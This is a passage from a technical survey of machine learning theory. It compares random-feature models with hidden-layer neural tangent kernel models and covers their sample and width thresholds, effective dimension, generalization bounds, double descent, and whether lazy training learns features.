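Ghorbani and colleagues qualify this advantage. If p is the number of trainable weights, then p = m for random features and p = md for the hidden-layer tangent model. Both models fit degree ℓ when p lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), so Ghorbani and colleagues conclude in the published version of their paper that the models have the same approximation power for a given p. For both models, the error plotted against log p/log d is a staircase that drops at each whole number. They also mention an earlier result in which random features had some advantage at equal p, but only in a special case.

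The remaining difference is the amount of computation. A random-feature model with p weights has p neurons, and each computes an inner product with d terms, so a prediction takes on the order of pd operations. A hidden-layer tangent model with p weights has only p/d neurons. Each computes two inner products, w·x and b·x, so a prediction takes on the order of p operations. Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that the number of operations in each step of stochastic gradient descent differs by the same factor of d.

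The table applies these results to d = 100, with an activation that has all the necessary Hermite coefficients.

| Model | Neurons | Trainable weights | Degree fitted | Multiplications per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Hidden-layer tangent | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | about 200,000 |
| Random features | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 | about 10 million |

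With 1,000 neurons each, the random-feature model fits linear functions and the hidden-layer tangent model fits quadratic ones. But the tangent model has 100 times as many trainable weights. A random-feature model with that many trainable weights also fits quadratic functions, though it needs about 50 times as many multiplications per prediction as the tangent model.

The theorems describe a limit, and at d = 100 the transition from one fitted degree to the next is gradual. A random-feature model with 1,000 neurons can capture up to 1,000/5,049, or 20%, of a typical quadratic harmonic. By the same calculation, either model with 100,000 trainable weights can capture up to 58% of a typical cubic harmonic, although by both theorems it can fit none of the cubic part in the limit. The "degree fitted" column therefore lists the degrees that a model fits well, and the model may also fit part of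 the next one.

### Plain ReLU misses a step

The upper bound for the hidden-layer tangent model does not cover plain ReLU at every degree. Ghorbani and colleagues point this out, but they incorrectly state that the Hermite coefficients of ReLU vanish for even k. Their formula gives nonzero coefficients for the slope σ′ only at k = 0 and odd k. The k-th coefficient of σ equals the (k − 1)-th coefficient of σ′ by integration by parts, so the coefficients of ReLU are nonzero for k = 1 and every even k, and vanish for odd k from 3 upwards. This agrees with the odd frequencies that both kernels lack without biases.

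The correction affects the degrees in the table. Plain ReLU has nonzero coefficients at degrees 0, 1 and 2, so the theorems cover quadratic functions for both models, which neither could fit if the even coefficients vanished. The first failure is at degree 3, where adding neurons doesn't help. A plain ReLU network with only its hidden layer trained therefore gains almost nothing as the width grows from d² to d³, the range in which it would otherwise learn cubic functions.

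Shifting the activation to max(z − u, 0) restores the missing coefficients for almost every nonzero u, much as random biases would. Ghorbani and colleagues use the shift instead of random biases because random biases complicate the proof.

### Simulations with quadratic and cubic targets

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the predictions using a shifted ReLU with u = 0.5. One target was quadratic, the sum of the squares of the first half of the coordinates minus that of the second half. The other was cubic, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. The quadratic target has no linear part, and the cubic one has almost no part of degree 2 or lower, so a model that can fit only those lower degrees should do no better than predicting a constant.

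Each model was fitted by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when there were more weights than examples, and its error was measured on 1,500 new inputs. On the quadratic target, the random-feature model did not beat the constant prediction in any of the four dimensions tested, from 20 to 100. The hidden-layer tangent model did beat it in 30 and 50 dimensions, and its error appeared to fall towards zero as the number of examples grew. On the cubic target, the hidden-layer tangent model did no better than the constant prediction. The error of both models peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of trainable weights.

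A further simulation shows that these failures depend on the directions of the hidden weights. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the same cubic target but pointed each hidden weight vector along a coordinate axis, with a random length. When they trained only the last layer, the error fell well below that of the constant prediction. This is still a random-feature model, but its features suit a target that is a sum of functions of single coordinates, and choosing them required knowing that form in advance.

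### Unlimited neurons and a limited amount of data

At infinite width, both models become kernel methods, and the number of training examples n determines the degree. Suppose n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), again well separated from both. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that no kernel method with a rotation-invariant kernel can have an error noticeably below R(ℓ). Kernel ridge regression achieves R(ℓ), even with noisy labels, if the kernel contains every degree up to ℓ and the regularisation is weak enough.

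The result is the same for the random-feature kernel and the hidden-layer tangent kernel, so the tangent kernel no longer fits an extra degree. It also holds for the full tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. With d = 100 and 1,000 examples, all these kernels fit the linear part of the target and little else. With 100,000 examples, they also fit the quadratic part. Each kernel needs d³ examples, up to a factor of a small power of d, to do better than a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁.

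The lower bound follows from the theorem on random features in a single step. The prediction of a kernel method,

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

has the form of a random-feature model with n neurons if the kernel is rotation-invariant. The training inputs then play the role of the hidden weights, and the kernel plays the role of the activation. Each training example supplies a single adjustable coefficient cᵢ, whichever kernel is in use. The d weights per neuron that help the hidden-layer tangent model at finite width have no counterpart in this count.

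Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain the upper bound through the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Under their normalisation, the matrix has one eigenvalue of order n, d eigenvalues of order n/d, about d²/2 of order n/d², and so on up to degree ℓ. The parts of the kernel with degree above ℓ add almost exactly a constant γ times the identity matrix, which acts like ridge regularisation even if the regression has none. The regression barely shrinks the target along directions whose eigenvalues are much larger than γ. Degree-k directions meet this condition when n is much larger than d^k. The target's higher-degree components behave like noise in the labels.

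Close to a threshold, where n is comparable to d^ℓ/ℓ!, the kernel only partially fits the degree-ℓ part of the target. The test error can peak there if the effective regularisation is weak, or if the degree-ℓ part is small compared with the noise and the higher-degree parts.

### When both neurons and data are limited

Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that the smaller of the number of neurons m and the number of examples n determines what a random-feature model learns. Misiakiewicz and Montanari present this as a theorem for cases where m, n and the whole-number powers of d are all well separated. In the theorem, m and n play symmetric roles because swapping the inputs with the hidden weights only transposes the feature matrix. Adding neurons lowers the test error until m is somewhat larger than n, after which the model performs as well as its infinite-width kernel.

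For the hidden-layer tangent model, the corresponding condition is that the number of trainable weights, md, exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. The test error then differs from that of the infinite-width kernel by at most the order of √(n/(md)), up to logarithms. With d = 100 and 100,000 examples, random features need more than 100,000 neurons to match their kernel, while the hidden-layer tangent model needs more than 1,000. Both models then fit polynomials of the same degree, so training the hidden layer reduces the number of neurons needed but not the number of examples.

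The lectures illustrate this with a simulation in 20 dimensions, using up to 4,304 examples. The training error vanished once md reached n. As md grew further, the test error levelled off at the value for the infinite-width kernel.

### Data near a low-dimensional subspace

These thresholds seem too pessimistic for real data. Kernel methods trained on 60,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels do clearly better than linear regression, although by these thresholds they should learn little more than a linear function, because d = 784 gives 307,719 quadratic harmonics, far more than the number of images. This is probably because the theorems assume inputs that vary equally in all directions, whereas images vary mostly in a few.

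Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), model this situation by splitting the input into two parts. A signal part lies in a subspace of dimension d₀, much smaller than d, and has variance r² in each direction, with r² of at least 1. A noise part fills the other d − d₀ directions with variance 1. The target depends only on the signal part. The dimension d in the thresholds then gives way to an effective dimension,

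D = max(d₀, d/r²).

The variance of w·x for a random direction w gives an intuition for this formula. When all d coordinates have equal variance, each contributes a fraction 1/d of the total. In the new model, a signal coordinate contributes

r²/(r²d₀ + d − d₀),

which is the share of one coordinate among d₀ + (d − d₀)/r². This number is within a factor of about two of D. When r² is large enough, the noise hardly affects the neurons, and the models behave as if someone had removed the noise coordinates beforehand.

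Kernel ridge regression fits degree ℓ when n is between D^ℓ and D^(ℓ+1). With unlimited data and m in the same range, random features fit degree ℓ and the hidden-layer tangent model fits degree ℓ + 1. The tangent model therefore still gains one degree at equal width, but it no longer matches random features at equal numbers of trainable weights. To fit degree ℓ + 1, it needs about D^ℓ neurons and therefore D^ℓ·d weights, while random features need only D^(ℓ+1). Each vector bᵣ still has d entries, and most of them multiply noise coordinates, which don't affect the target. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that only about mD of the md weights matter.

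The next table shows the rough requirements for fitting a quadratic target when d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The examples column applies to both infinite-width kernels, and the neurons and weights columns apply when data is unlimited.

| Signal variance r² | Effective dimension D | Examples | Random-feature neurons (and weights) | Hidden-layer tangent neurons | Hidden-layer tangent weights |
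|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 million | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 128 | 131,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 256 | 16 | 16,000 |

The theorems in this later paper assume infinitely differentiable activations and kernels, which excludes ReLU, but all the experiments used ReLU. In these dimensions, the researchers trained each model on about a million examples of a degree-4 polynomial and varied r². Random features had a lower error than the hidden-layer tangent model with the same number of trainable weights. When they plotted the error against the logarithm of the effective number of weights, divided by log D, the curves for different values of r² nearly coincided. Plotting the error of kernel regression with the tangent kernel against log n/log D gave a similar result. This error reached that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ roughly where log n/log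 D equalled ℓ.

The same researchers tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. Most of the variation in these images is in their low spatial frequencies. On the original images, a trained two-layer network, both linearised models, both kernels and quadratic regression had similar accuracy, and only linear regression was clearly worse. The researchers then added noise to the high frequencies of both the training and test images, which spread the variance over more directions and so raised the effective dimension. The accuracy of the kernels and linearised models fell quickly, while that of the trained network fell less.

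A low effective dimension helps a kernel only if the target depends on the directions in which the data vary most. Another test replaced the low frequencies of each image with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs kept their few dominant directions, but these no longer carried any information about the label. As more frequencies were replaced, the accuracy of the tangent kernels fell much faster than that of trained networks with the same number of layers.

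## Test error when the hidden layers are trained to fit the data exactly

A wide enough network can fit random labels as exactly as real ones, so zero training error alone gives no information about test error. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found a number that is informative about test error. It measures how hard the labels are to fit, and it depends only on the training data and the kernel. Computing it for the hidden-layer tangent kernel and for the random-feature kernel shows which targets suit each kernel.

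### A bound that depends on the labels

Arora and colleagues train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network whose output weights stay frozen at ±1. The inputs have length 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The loss on a single example also lies between 0 and 1, is zero for a correct prediction, and changes by no more than the prediction does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new input after enough training is at most

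√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n)).

Here H is the infinite-width Gram matrix of the hidden-layer tangent kernel, scaled to have ½ on its diagonal. λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The width m must exceed a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, but it does not appear in the bound.

yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared length of the minimum-norm solution ΦᵀH⁻¹y, so it equals the squared distance that the weights move and the squared RKHS norm of the fitted function. If vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H, it also equals the sum of (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ. The weights therefore move a shorter distance to fit labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

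The proof gets from distance to test error by bounding how well networks within a distance B of the initial weights could fit random signs ε₁, …, εₙ. In the linearised model, the largest possible average of εᵢf(xᵢ) is B‖Φᵀε‖/n. Averaged over the signs, this is at most B√(trace H)/n, which equals B/√(2n) because every diagonal entry of H is ½. A standard theorem limits the gap between training and test loss to twice this value plus a lower-order term. The training loss is close to zero, and substituting B² = yᵀH⁻¹y gives the first term of the bound.

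For random ±1 labels, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the trace of H⁻¹, which is at least 2n because the eigenvalues of H have mean ½. When yᵀH⁻¹y equals this average, the first term is at least 2, too large to be useful for a loss that never exceeds 1, as expected for random labels. If the labels come from a function in the RKHS, that function fits the data, so the minimum-norm interpolant cannot have a larger norm. Its squared norm, yᵀH⁻¹y, therefore stays bounded as n grows, and the first term falls as 1/√n.

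The theorem covers the trained network as well as its linearisation, and this requires the initial function f₀ to be small. Arora and colleagues make f₀ small by drawing the hidden weights with a small standard deviation. This leaves the hidden-layer tangent kernel unchanged but requires a wider network, because smaller weights start closer to the points where neurons switch on or off.

The cost of the labels also affects whether the linearisation is accurate. For smooth models, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that an exact fit exists near the linearised solution if

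L √(yᵀK⁻¹y) ≤ ¼ √λ_min,

where y now stands for the labels minus the initial outputs, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix K, and L limits how much the gradient features change per unit of weight movement. Hard labels therefore strain the linearisation as well as the bound. In a random-feature model the features never change, so L is zero and the condition always holds.

### Two inputs at 60 degrees

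The argument from distance to test error uses only the norm of the solution and the trace of the Gram matrix, so it also applies to the random-feature kernel. A fair comparison requires both kernels to have the same diagonal, because doubling a kernel halves the squared norm needed to fit any set of labels.

Both kernels equal ½ on the diagonal. For two unit inputs at 60°, the hidden-layer tangent kernel gives a similarity of 1/6 and the random-feature kernel gives 0.3045. If the similarity is k, the 2 × 2 Gram matrix K has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ + k and ½ − k. For a vector y of ±1 labels, yᵀK⁻¹y is therefore 2/(½ + k) when the labels are equal and 2/(½ − k) when they are opposite. The table also gives these values for two inputs with u = 0.99, which are about 8° apart.

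| Angle | Labels | Hidden-layer tangent kernel | Random-feature kernel | Full tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 60° | (1, −1) | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| 8° | (1, 1) | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| 8° | (1, −1) | 73 | 412 | 124 |

When two inputs are separated by a small angle θ, the random-feature kernel needs a slightly smaller squared norm than the hidden-layer tangent kernel to fit labels that agree, but a much larger one to fit labels that differ. As θ shrinks, the squared norm needed to fit opposite labels grows as 1/θ for the hidden-layer tangent kernel and as 1/θ² for the random-feature kernel. Training the hidden layer therefore works better for targets that change rapidly between neighbouring inputs, and training the last layer works better for nearly constant targets.

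The eigenvalues on the sphere give the same result for whole functions. In three dimensions, when the target is a harmonic of degree 8, the random-feature kernel requires 24 times as many examples as the hidden-layer tangent kernel to bring the first term of the bound down to a given value. For a constant target, it requires a third as many. These ratios compare upper bounds, and the actual test errors may differ by less.

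### Real labels and simple polynomials

Arora and colleagues computed H for two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) and two classes of CIFAR (small colour photographs). The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, so gradient descent fitted the true labels faster. It was slowest on labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

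They then replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones and trained each network until it converged. The first term of the bound, which depends on the labels, closely followed the rise in test error. This is good evidence that the term reflects how the labels affect test error, but the experiment used only the hidden-layer tangent kernel, so it does not compare that kernel with random features.

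For a target of the form α(β·x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that

√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖^p

for any number of examples. The bounds for several such terms add up, which also covers functions like cos(β·x) − 1, an infinite sum of even powers.

For x₁², the complexity measure is at most 36, so 7,200 examples bring the first term down to 0.1. This number does not depend on the dimension d, but it is consistent with the roughly d² examples that any rotation-invariant kernel needs for a quadratic target in high dimension, because x₁² hardly varies on the unit sphere. With d = 100, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.014, so predicting zero already gives an error well below 0.1. Multiplying the target by about d makes it vary by an amount of order one, but also multiplies the complexity measure by d², so the required number of examples is again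 of order d².

### Exact fits with only the bottom layer trained

Arora and colleagues' bound does not show how the error changes with width, and as an upper bound it cannot show that a target is out of reach. Ju and colleagues address both questions for the linearised network with only the bottom layer trained, no biases, and inputs uniform on the sphere. Their learnable functions have the form

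f(x) = ∫ (x·z) (π − arccos(x·z))/(2π) g(z) dμ(z),

where μ is the uniform distribution on the sphere and the average of |g| is finite. Such a function is a weighted average of copies of the kernel, one centred on each point z. Kernel regression produces a function of the same form, with all the weight of g on the training inputs.

Ju and colleagues' main theorem requires g to be bounded, which is a stronger condition than a finite RKHS norm. If the target has coefficient a on a harmonic with eigenvalue μₖ, then g has a coefficient proportional to a/μₖ, whereas the RKHS norm divides a only by √μₖ. They also treat the case where g is concentrated on a single point, but their error bound then falls more slowly with n.

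For a bounded g, the error at almost any new input is, with high probability, at most about

1/√n + √(Jn/m) + √(Jn) ‖ε‖.

The vector ε contains the noise in the n labels, and J is a number of order n^(2(d−1)) for fixed d. (The exact theorem has tuning parameters that make the powers of n and m slightly worse.)

- The first term is the error that remains at infinite width. It vanishes as the number of examples grows.
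- The second term is the price of a finite width. It falls as 1/√m, so adding neurons keeps lowering the bound.
- The third term is the effect of label noise, and it does not depend on the width. Additional neurons neither remove the noise nor amplify it without limit.

The factor J comes from a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, and it makes the theorem require very wide networks. Even for 50 examples in two dimensions, the theorem requires about 98 million neurons, while one of Ju and colleagues' simulations used 20,000. Keeping the second term small requires a width above the order of n^(2d−1), which is 10⁵⁷ for 1,000 examples in ten dimensions. The noise term is also loose. It grows with n, but in a simulation the effect of noise hardly changed as n increased.

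The lower bound is simpler. At infinite width the fitted function always belongs to the learnable set, so its root-mean-square error is at least the distance from the target to that set, however many examples there are. Without biases, the set contains no odd frequencies above 1. Ju and colleagues state that for odd powers such as (x·a)³ this distance is the full norm of the target, but such powers also have a linear part, which the model can learn. On the circle,

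cos³θ = ¾ cos θ + ¼ cos 3θ,

and only the second term, a tenth of the mean square, is out of reach.

A simulation with n = 50 and d = 2 shows both cases. Each target was a sum of sin kθ + cos kθ, over the frequencies k = 0, 1, 2 and 4 for the first target and k = 3, 5, 7 and 9 for the second. Both targets have a mean square of 4, so predicting zero everywhere gives the same error for both. As the width grew, the linearised model's error fell far below this level for the first target, but it stayed above this level at every width for the second.

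In the second case, the error must exceed that of predicting zero. Every function the model can produce is orthogonal to the target, so the mean squared error is the mean square of the target plus that of the prediction. Fitting the training labels exactly forces the prediction away from zero and so increases the error. Ju and colleagues also trained the original nonlinear network by gradient descent, and its error followed a similar pattern for both targets.

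### Double descent and the choice of limit

In double descent, test error peaks when a model has just enough weights to fit the data exactly. Its feature matrix is then barely invertible, so small errors in the labels can produce very large weights. Test error falls again in larger models.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The Generalization Error of Random Features Regression*, calculated the error of random-feature models in a limit where the number of neurons, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. According to *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020), Mei and Montanari found the peak in both the bias and the variance of the prediction, and explicit regularisation smoothed it out.

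Ju and colleagues note that in this limit the random-feature model can learn only linear targets, whereas their own model learns far more complex ones. The limit explains this difference, because when n is proportional to d, it stays far below the d² examples needed to learn a quadratic target. The hidden-layer tangent kernel would fail there too. Ju and colleagues keep d fixed and let n grow, so their model can eventually learn polynomials of every degree in the kernel.

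Ba and colleagues separate the two effects by training each layer in the same proportional limit. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is linear with label noise of variance σ², and gradient flow runs without regularisation. When the last layer trains and m is smaller than n, the noise contributes an error of

σ² (m/n) / (1 − m/n).

This is σ² at m = n/2 and 9σ² at m = 0.9n, and it grows without bound as m approaches n. When the first layer trains in the lazy regime, the limiting error does not depend on m/n. The proof for the first layer assumes a smooth activation, large initial weights and neurons in cancelling pairs. Without the pairs, the initial function acts like extra label noise and raises the error. In experiments with ReLU networks and a nonlinear target, the peak again appeared only when the last layer was trained.

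Training the hidden layer, however, moves the peak to a much smaller width rather than removing it. The tangent model has md weights, so the number of weights reaches n at m = n/d, which stays constant when n and d grow in proportion. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the peak should lie near 1,000 neurons for random features and near 10 for the tangent model. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that a peak could occur at widths outside their limit, and Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations of the tangent model showed one.

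Another comparison in Ju and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. They contrast their model with linear regression on Gaussian and Fourier features, where the error eventually rises again as the number of features p grows. For Gaussian features, the mean squared error is

‖f‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

With 50 examples and no noise, the test error is half the target's mean square at p = 100 and 99% of it at p = 5,000. The error rises because the Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity, so each training example's effect on predictions for other inputs shrinks toward zero.

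As neurons are added to a ReLU random-feature model, its Gram matrix approaches that of κ₁, which assigns substantial similarity to different inputs, and its error levels off at that of kernel regression with κ₁. The rise back to the error of predicting zero is therefore specific to these particular Gaussian and Fourier features and is not evidence against training only the last layer.

### Training only the middle of three layers

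*On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* extends the analysis to two hidden layers, with widths m₁ and m₂ numbered from the input. Only the weights between the hidden layers are trained. The learnable functions are again weighted averages of copies of the kernel, with a bounded weight function g, and they include every polynomial even when the network has no biases. This set is strictly larger than the two-layer model's set without biases and at least as large as its set with biases. Training the other layers too would not enlarge it.

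For fixed d and large widths, the error bound has the order

1/√n + (1/√m₂ + (log m₁/m₁)^(1/4) + ‖ε‖/√n) · n^(2/(d−1) + 1/2) √(log n),

leaving out the factors that depend on g. The two widths enter very differently. At 10,000 neurons per layer, 1/√m₂ is 0.01 while the term with m₁ is 0.17. Bringing the m₁ term down to 0.01 as well would take about two billion neurons in the first hidden layer.

The fourth root probably comes from the sharp peak of the tangent kernel at identical inputs. A first layer of finite width m₁ estimates the similarity between two inputs with an error of order 1/√m₁, up to logarithms. The layer above applies a function that changes with the square root of the distance from perfect similarity, which turns an error of 1/√m₁ into m₁^(−1/4).

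Simulations are consistent with the second hidden layer mattering more, which an upper bound alone cannot prove. The target was x₁² + x₁³ in three dimensions, with 200 examples. Widening the second hidden layer with the first fixed at 200 neurons lowered the error more clearly, and to a lower level, than widening the first with the second fixed at 200. Both setups train m₁m₂ weights, so the number of trained weights cannot explain the difference.

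The three-layer model is also less sensitive to biases. Adding a bias to a two-layer network is equivalent to appending a constant b to the input and shrinking the rest to keep the length at 1. This changes the cosine between two inputs from u to (1 − b²)u + b². A common choice is b = 1/√(d + 1), the typical size of a single input coordinate, which is so small in high dimension that it barely changes the kernel. For d = 15, it gives two opposite inputs a cosine of −0.875 instead of −1, whereas b = 1/√2 gives them a cosine of 0 in any dimension.

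The effect appeared in simulations with infinitely wide models and a pure degree-3 harmonic as the target. For d = 2, all the models had similar errors except the two-layer model without biases, whose error stayed above that of predicting zero. For d = 15, the error of the two-layer model with the small bias was closer to that of the model with no bias, while the two-layer model with b = 1/√2 and the three-layer models still had similar errors. Two models with equally rich learnable sets can therefore have very different test errors at a given sample size.

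### How many neurons give optimal rates

When labels are noisy, fitting the data exactly leaves a test error that adding neurons does not remove. Theorems on optimal learning rates therefore assume ridge regularisation or early stopping of gradient descent. A learning rate here is the speed at which test error falls as the training set grows, and it is optimal if no method can achieve a faster one for every target of a given smoothness.

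*Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) calculates how many neurons are enough to reach this rate. Its theorem covers ridge regression, gradient descent and accelerated variants of gradient descent, and it allows several features per neuron, as in tangent kernels. The paper applies the theorem to networks with both layers trained, but the features of the hidden layer alone have the same form.

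The error rate and the required width depend on two numbers, r and b. The number r measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. It is ½ for a target with finite RKHS norm and smaller for rougher targets. The number b (no longer a bias) describes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay, with the i-th largest falling as i^(−1/b). If 2r + b > 1 and r ≤ ½, the squared error falls as n^(−2r/(2r+b)), and a width of order n^(1/(2r+b)) log n is enough. For r = ½ and b = 1, this width is of order √n log n, which matches earlier results for ridge regression.

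The theorem lets us compare the two kernels on the same target, an even function on the sphere in four dimensions with two square-integrable derivatives. This function has a finite norm under the hidden-layer tangent kernel but generally not under the random-feature kernel. The eigenvalue decay of each kernel gives the values below, which omit constants and logarithms.

| | Hidden-layer tangent kernel | Random-feature kernel |
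|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues at degree k | k⁻⁴ | k⁻⁶ |
| r | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| b | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Squared error | n^(−4/7) | n^(−4/7) |
| Sufficient neurons | n^(4/7) | n^(6/7) |
| Sufficient neurons for a million examples | 2,700 | 139,000 |

Both kernels reach the same rate, even though the target lies outside one of the two function spaces. The random-feature model may need more neurons, and it needs weaker regularisation. The number of gradient descent steps grows with the same powers of n as the number of neurons. The neuron counts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the gap between the models could be smaller in practice.

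Choosing the width and the stopping time from these formulas requires r and b, which are unknown for real data. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* replaces the formulas with a rule that uses the data and an estimate of the noise variance. The rule tries widths that increase by a constant factor. At each width, it stops training once the remaining training error, smoothed at several scales, is no larger than noise would produce. It accepts the width if the width is large enough for the number of directions the model has effectively fitted by then.

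This procedure attains the optimal rate for every target with finite RKHS norm, without a separate validation set. The version for neural networks assumes a smooth activation and trains both layers. In simulations with random features for the Gaussian kernel, the rule typically selected about d√n features, and using more hardly changed the test error. One of the data sets had 800 examples with eight inputs each, so d√n was about 226.

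## What neither model learns because its features stay fixed

The random-feature model and the hidden-layer tangent model both use features fixed by the random initial weights. A network outside the lazy regime can turn its neurons towards the directions that matter for the task. For some simple targets, it then needs far fewer neurons or training examples than either fixed-feature model.

### Gradients at random weights are random features

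The hidden-layer tangent model of a two-layer network,

f(x) = Σᵣ (bᵣ·x) σ′(wᵣ·x),

fits a linear model to features that depend only on random weights, just as Rahimi and Recht's method does. Chizat and colleagues show that both terms of the two-layer tangent kernel are random-feature kernels in this broad sense, because each is an average over independent neurons.

For ReLU, σ(z) = zσ′(z), so setting bᵣ = wᵣ in the formula gives the output of neuron r. With the same hidden weights, the hidden-layer tangent model can therefore represent every function the random-feature model can, even at finite width.

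In deeper networks, the features are no longer independent, as Chizat and colleagues point out. With two hidden layers, the gradient with respect to the weight from neuron j in the first layer to neuron i in the second is the output of neuron j times a factor specific to neuron i. If each layer has 1,000 neurons, the million features are products of only 2,000 numbers. The kernel still converges as the layers widen, but its error shrinks like that of an average over 1,000 independent terms rather than a million.

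### Whether lazy training changes the hidden representation

Jacot and colleagues observed that each hidden activation in a wide network barely changes during training, but the many small changes together have a large effect on the output. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that this rules out feature learning, because if no neuron's function changes, a neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance at initialisation. A commenter replied that combinations of many neurons could still change. The author agreed that some do, such as the combination whose coefficients are the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations.

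Comparing powers of the width m shows how much the two sides disagree. In the table, h(x) is the list of the m neuron outputs in a two-layer network whose last layer is frozen at ±1, and the sizes omit constants.

| Quantity | Typical size before training | Change during lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one neuron | 1 | 1/√m |
| The whole list h(x), measured by length | √m | 1 |
| Projection of h(x) onto a random direction | 1 | 1/√m |
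| Projection of h(x) onto the output weights | 1 | 1 |
| h(x)·h(x′) | m | 1 |
| h(x)·h(x′)/m | 1 | 1/m |

Only the network's output, which is the projection of h(x) onto the output weights, changes by as much as its initial size. The random-feature kernel h(x)·h(x′)/m, which determines what a new last layer could learn from the hidden neurons, changes by only about 1/m. After lazy training, a very wide hidden layer is therefore no more useful to a new last layer than a random one.

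The same limit applies to transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task continues training on another. Suppose a network has learned g and the new target is t. The tangent kernel has not changed, so further training produces g plus the kernel interpolant of t − g. If t = g, the error is zero. If t = −g, the network has to learn −2g, and its squared error is four times that of a network starting from the zero function. A network with useful features would benefit in both cases, because reversing the signs of its last-layer weights turns g into −g. The post states more generally that reversing the sign of the target can make helpful transfer harmful.

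*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) argues that the contrast between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. It proves that h(x)·h(x′), taken over the whole last hidden layer, changes during training even as the width grows. This inner product is not divided by the width, so the result agrees with the table, where a quantity of size m changes by about 1. The paper also considers a last hidden layer of finite width above infinitely wide ones. That layer's activations change noticeably, but this is a different limit from the one in which every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

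Their experiment does not settle the question either, because the networks did not follow lazy scaling over the widths tested. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8, a collection of English text. In the lazy regime, the average distance the last hidden layer moves should level off as the width m grows, and the movement of individual neurons should shrink as 1/√m. But when the width increased from 10,000 to 30,000 neurons per layer, the average distance rose from 4.9 to 10.6, and the largest change in a single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138.

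St-Arnaud and colleagues also question an experiment by Yang and Hu, in which the word representations of an infinitely wide lazy network were useless for solving word analogies. That network had one hidden layer and received each word as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, so different words had independent representations. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that a second hidden layer and ReLU activations remove this independence. But any two different one-hot vectors are perpendicular, so after two wide ReLU layers every pair of different words has the same similarity, 0.49, which gives no information about which words are related.

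### Whether a wide last layer can replace feature learning

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, claims that freezing the feature weights gives nothing up at infinite width, because the last layer can select the useful features from an infinite supply. For a two-layer network, the argument starts from

f(x) = ∫ p(w) a(w) σ(w·x) dw,

where p is the density of the hidden weights and a(w) is the output weight of a neuron with hidden weights w. Feature learning moves neurons and so changes p into another density q. Keeping p and multiplying a(w) by q(w)/p(w) gives the same function. Sernau's theorem turns each small update of the density into an update of the last layer in this way, assuming that p is differentiable and that every weight vector is possible.

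The reweighting is valid, but it can require very large output weights. If p is a standard Gaussian and q is the same Gaussian shifted by a distance s, the mean square of q/p under p is exp(s²). A typical hidden weight vector has length √d, so bringing most neurons to within roughly 45° of a chosen direction requires a shift of √d. The mean square is then e^d, or about 3 × 10⁴³ for d = 100. Gradient descent on the last layer finds the interpolant with the smallest norm, so it does not select this reweighting if a function with a smaller norm fits the training data. The norm can even be infinite, as it is under both kernels when the target is a single ReLU neuron and d is at least 3.

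Sernau's result therefore concerns what an infinite network can represent and how far it can reduce its training loss. It doesn't bound the number of neurons or examples needed. Sernau also uses "NTK" for the kernel of the last layer alone, reasoning that infinite width freezes the features anyway. This last-layer kernel is the random-feature kernel, and its predictions differ from those of the full tangent kernel.

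The accompanying experiment replaced the fully connected blocks in a six-layer transformer. Blocks trained with a standard kernel construction did worse than ordinary blocks whose first weight matrix was frozen. Neither kind could learn features, so the lack of feature learning cannot explain this gap. A kernel that imitates the optimiser Adam closed the gap with the frozen blocks but did not match the fully trained ones. Sernau left the remaining comparison at large widths to future work.

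### A single neuron as the target

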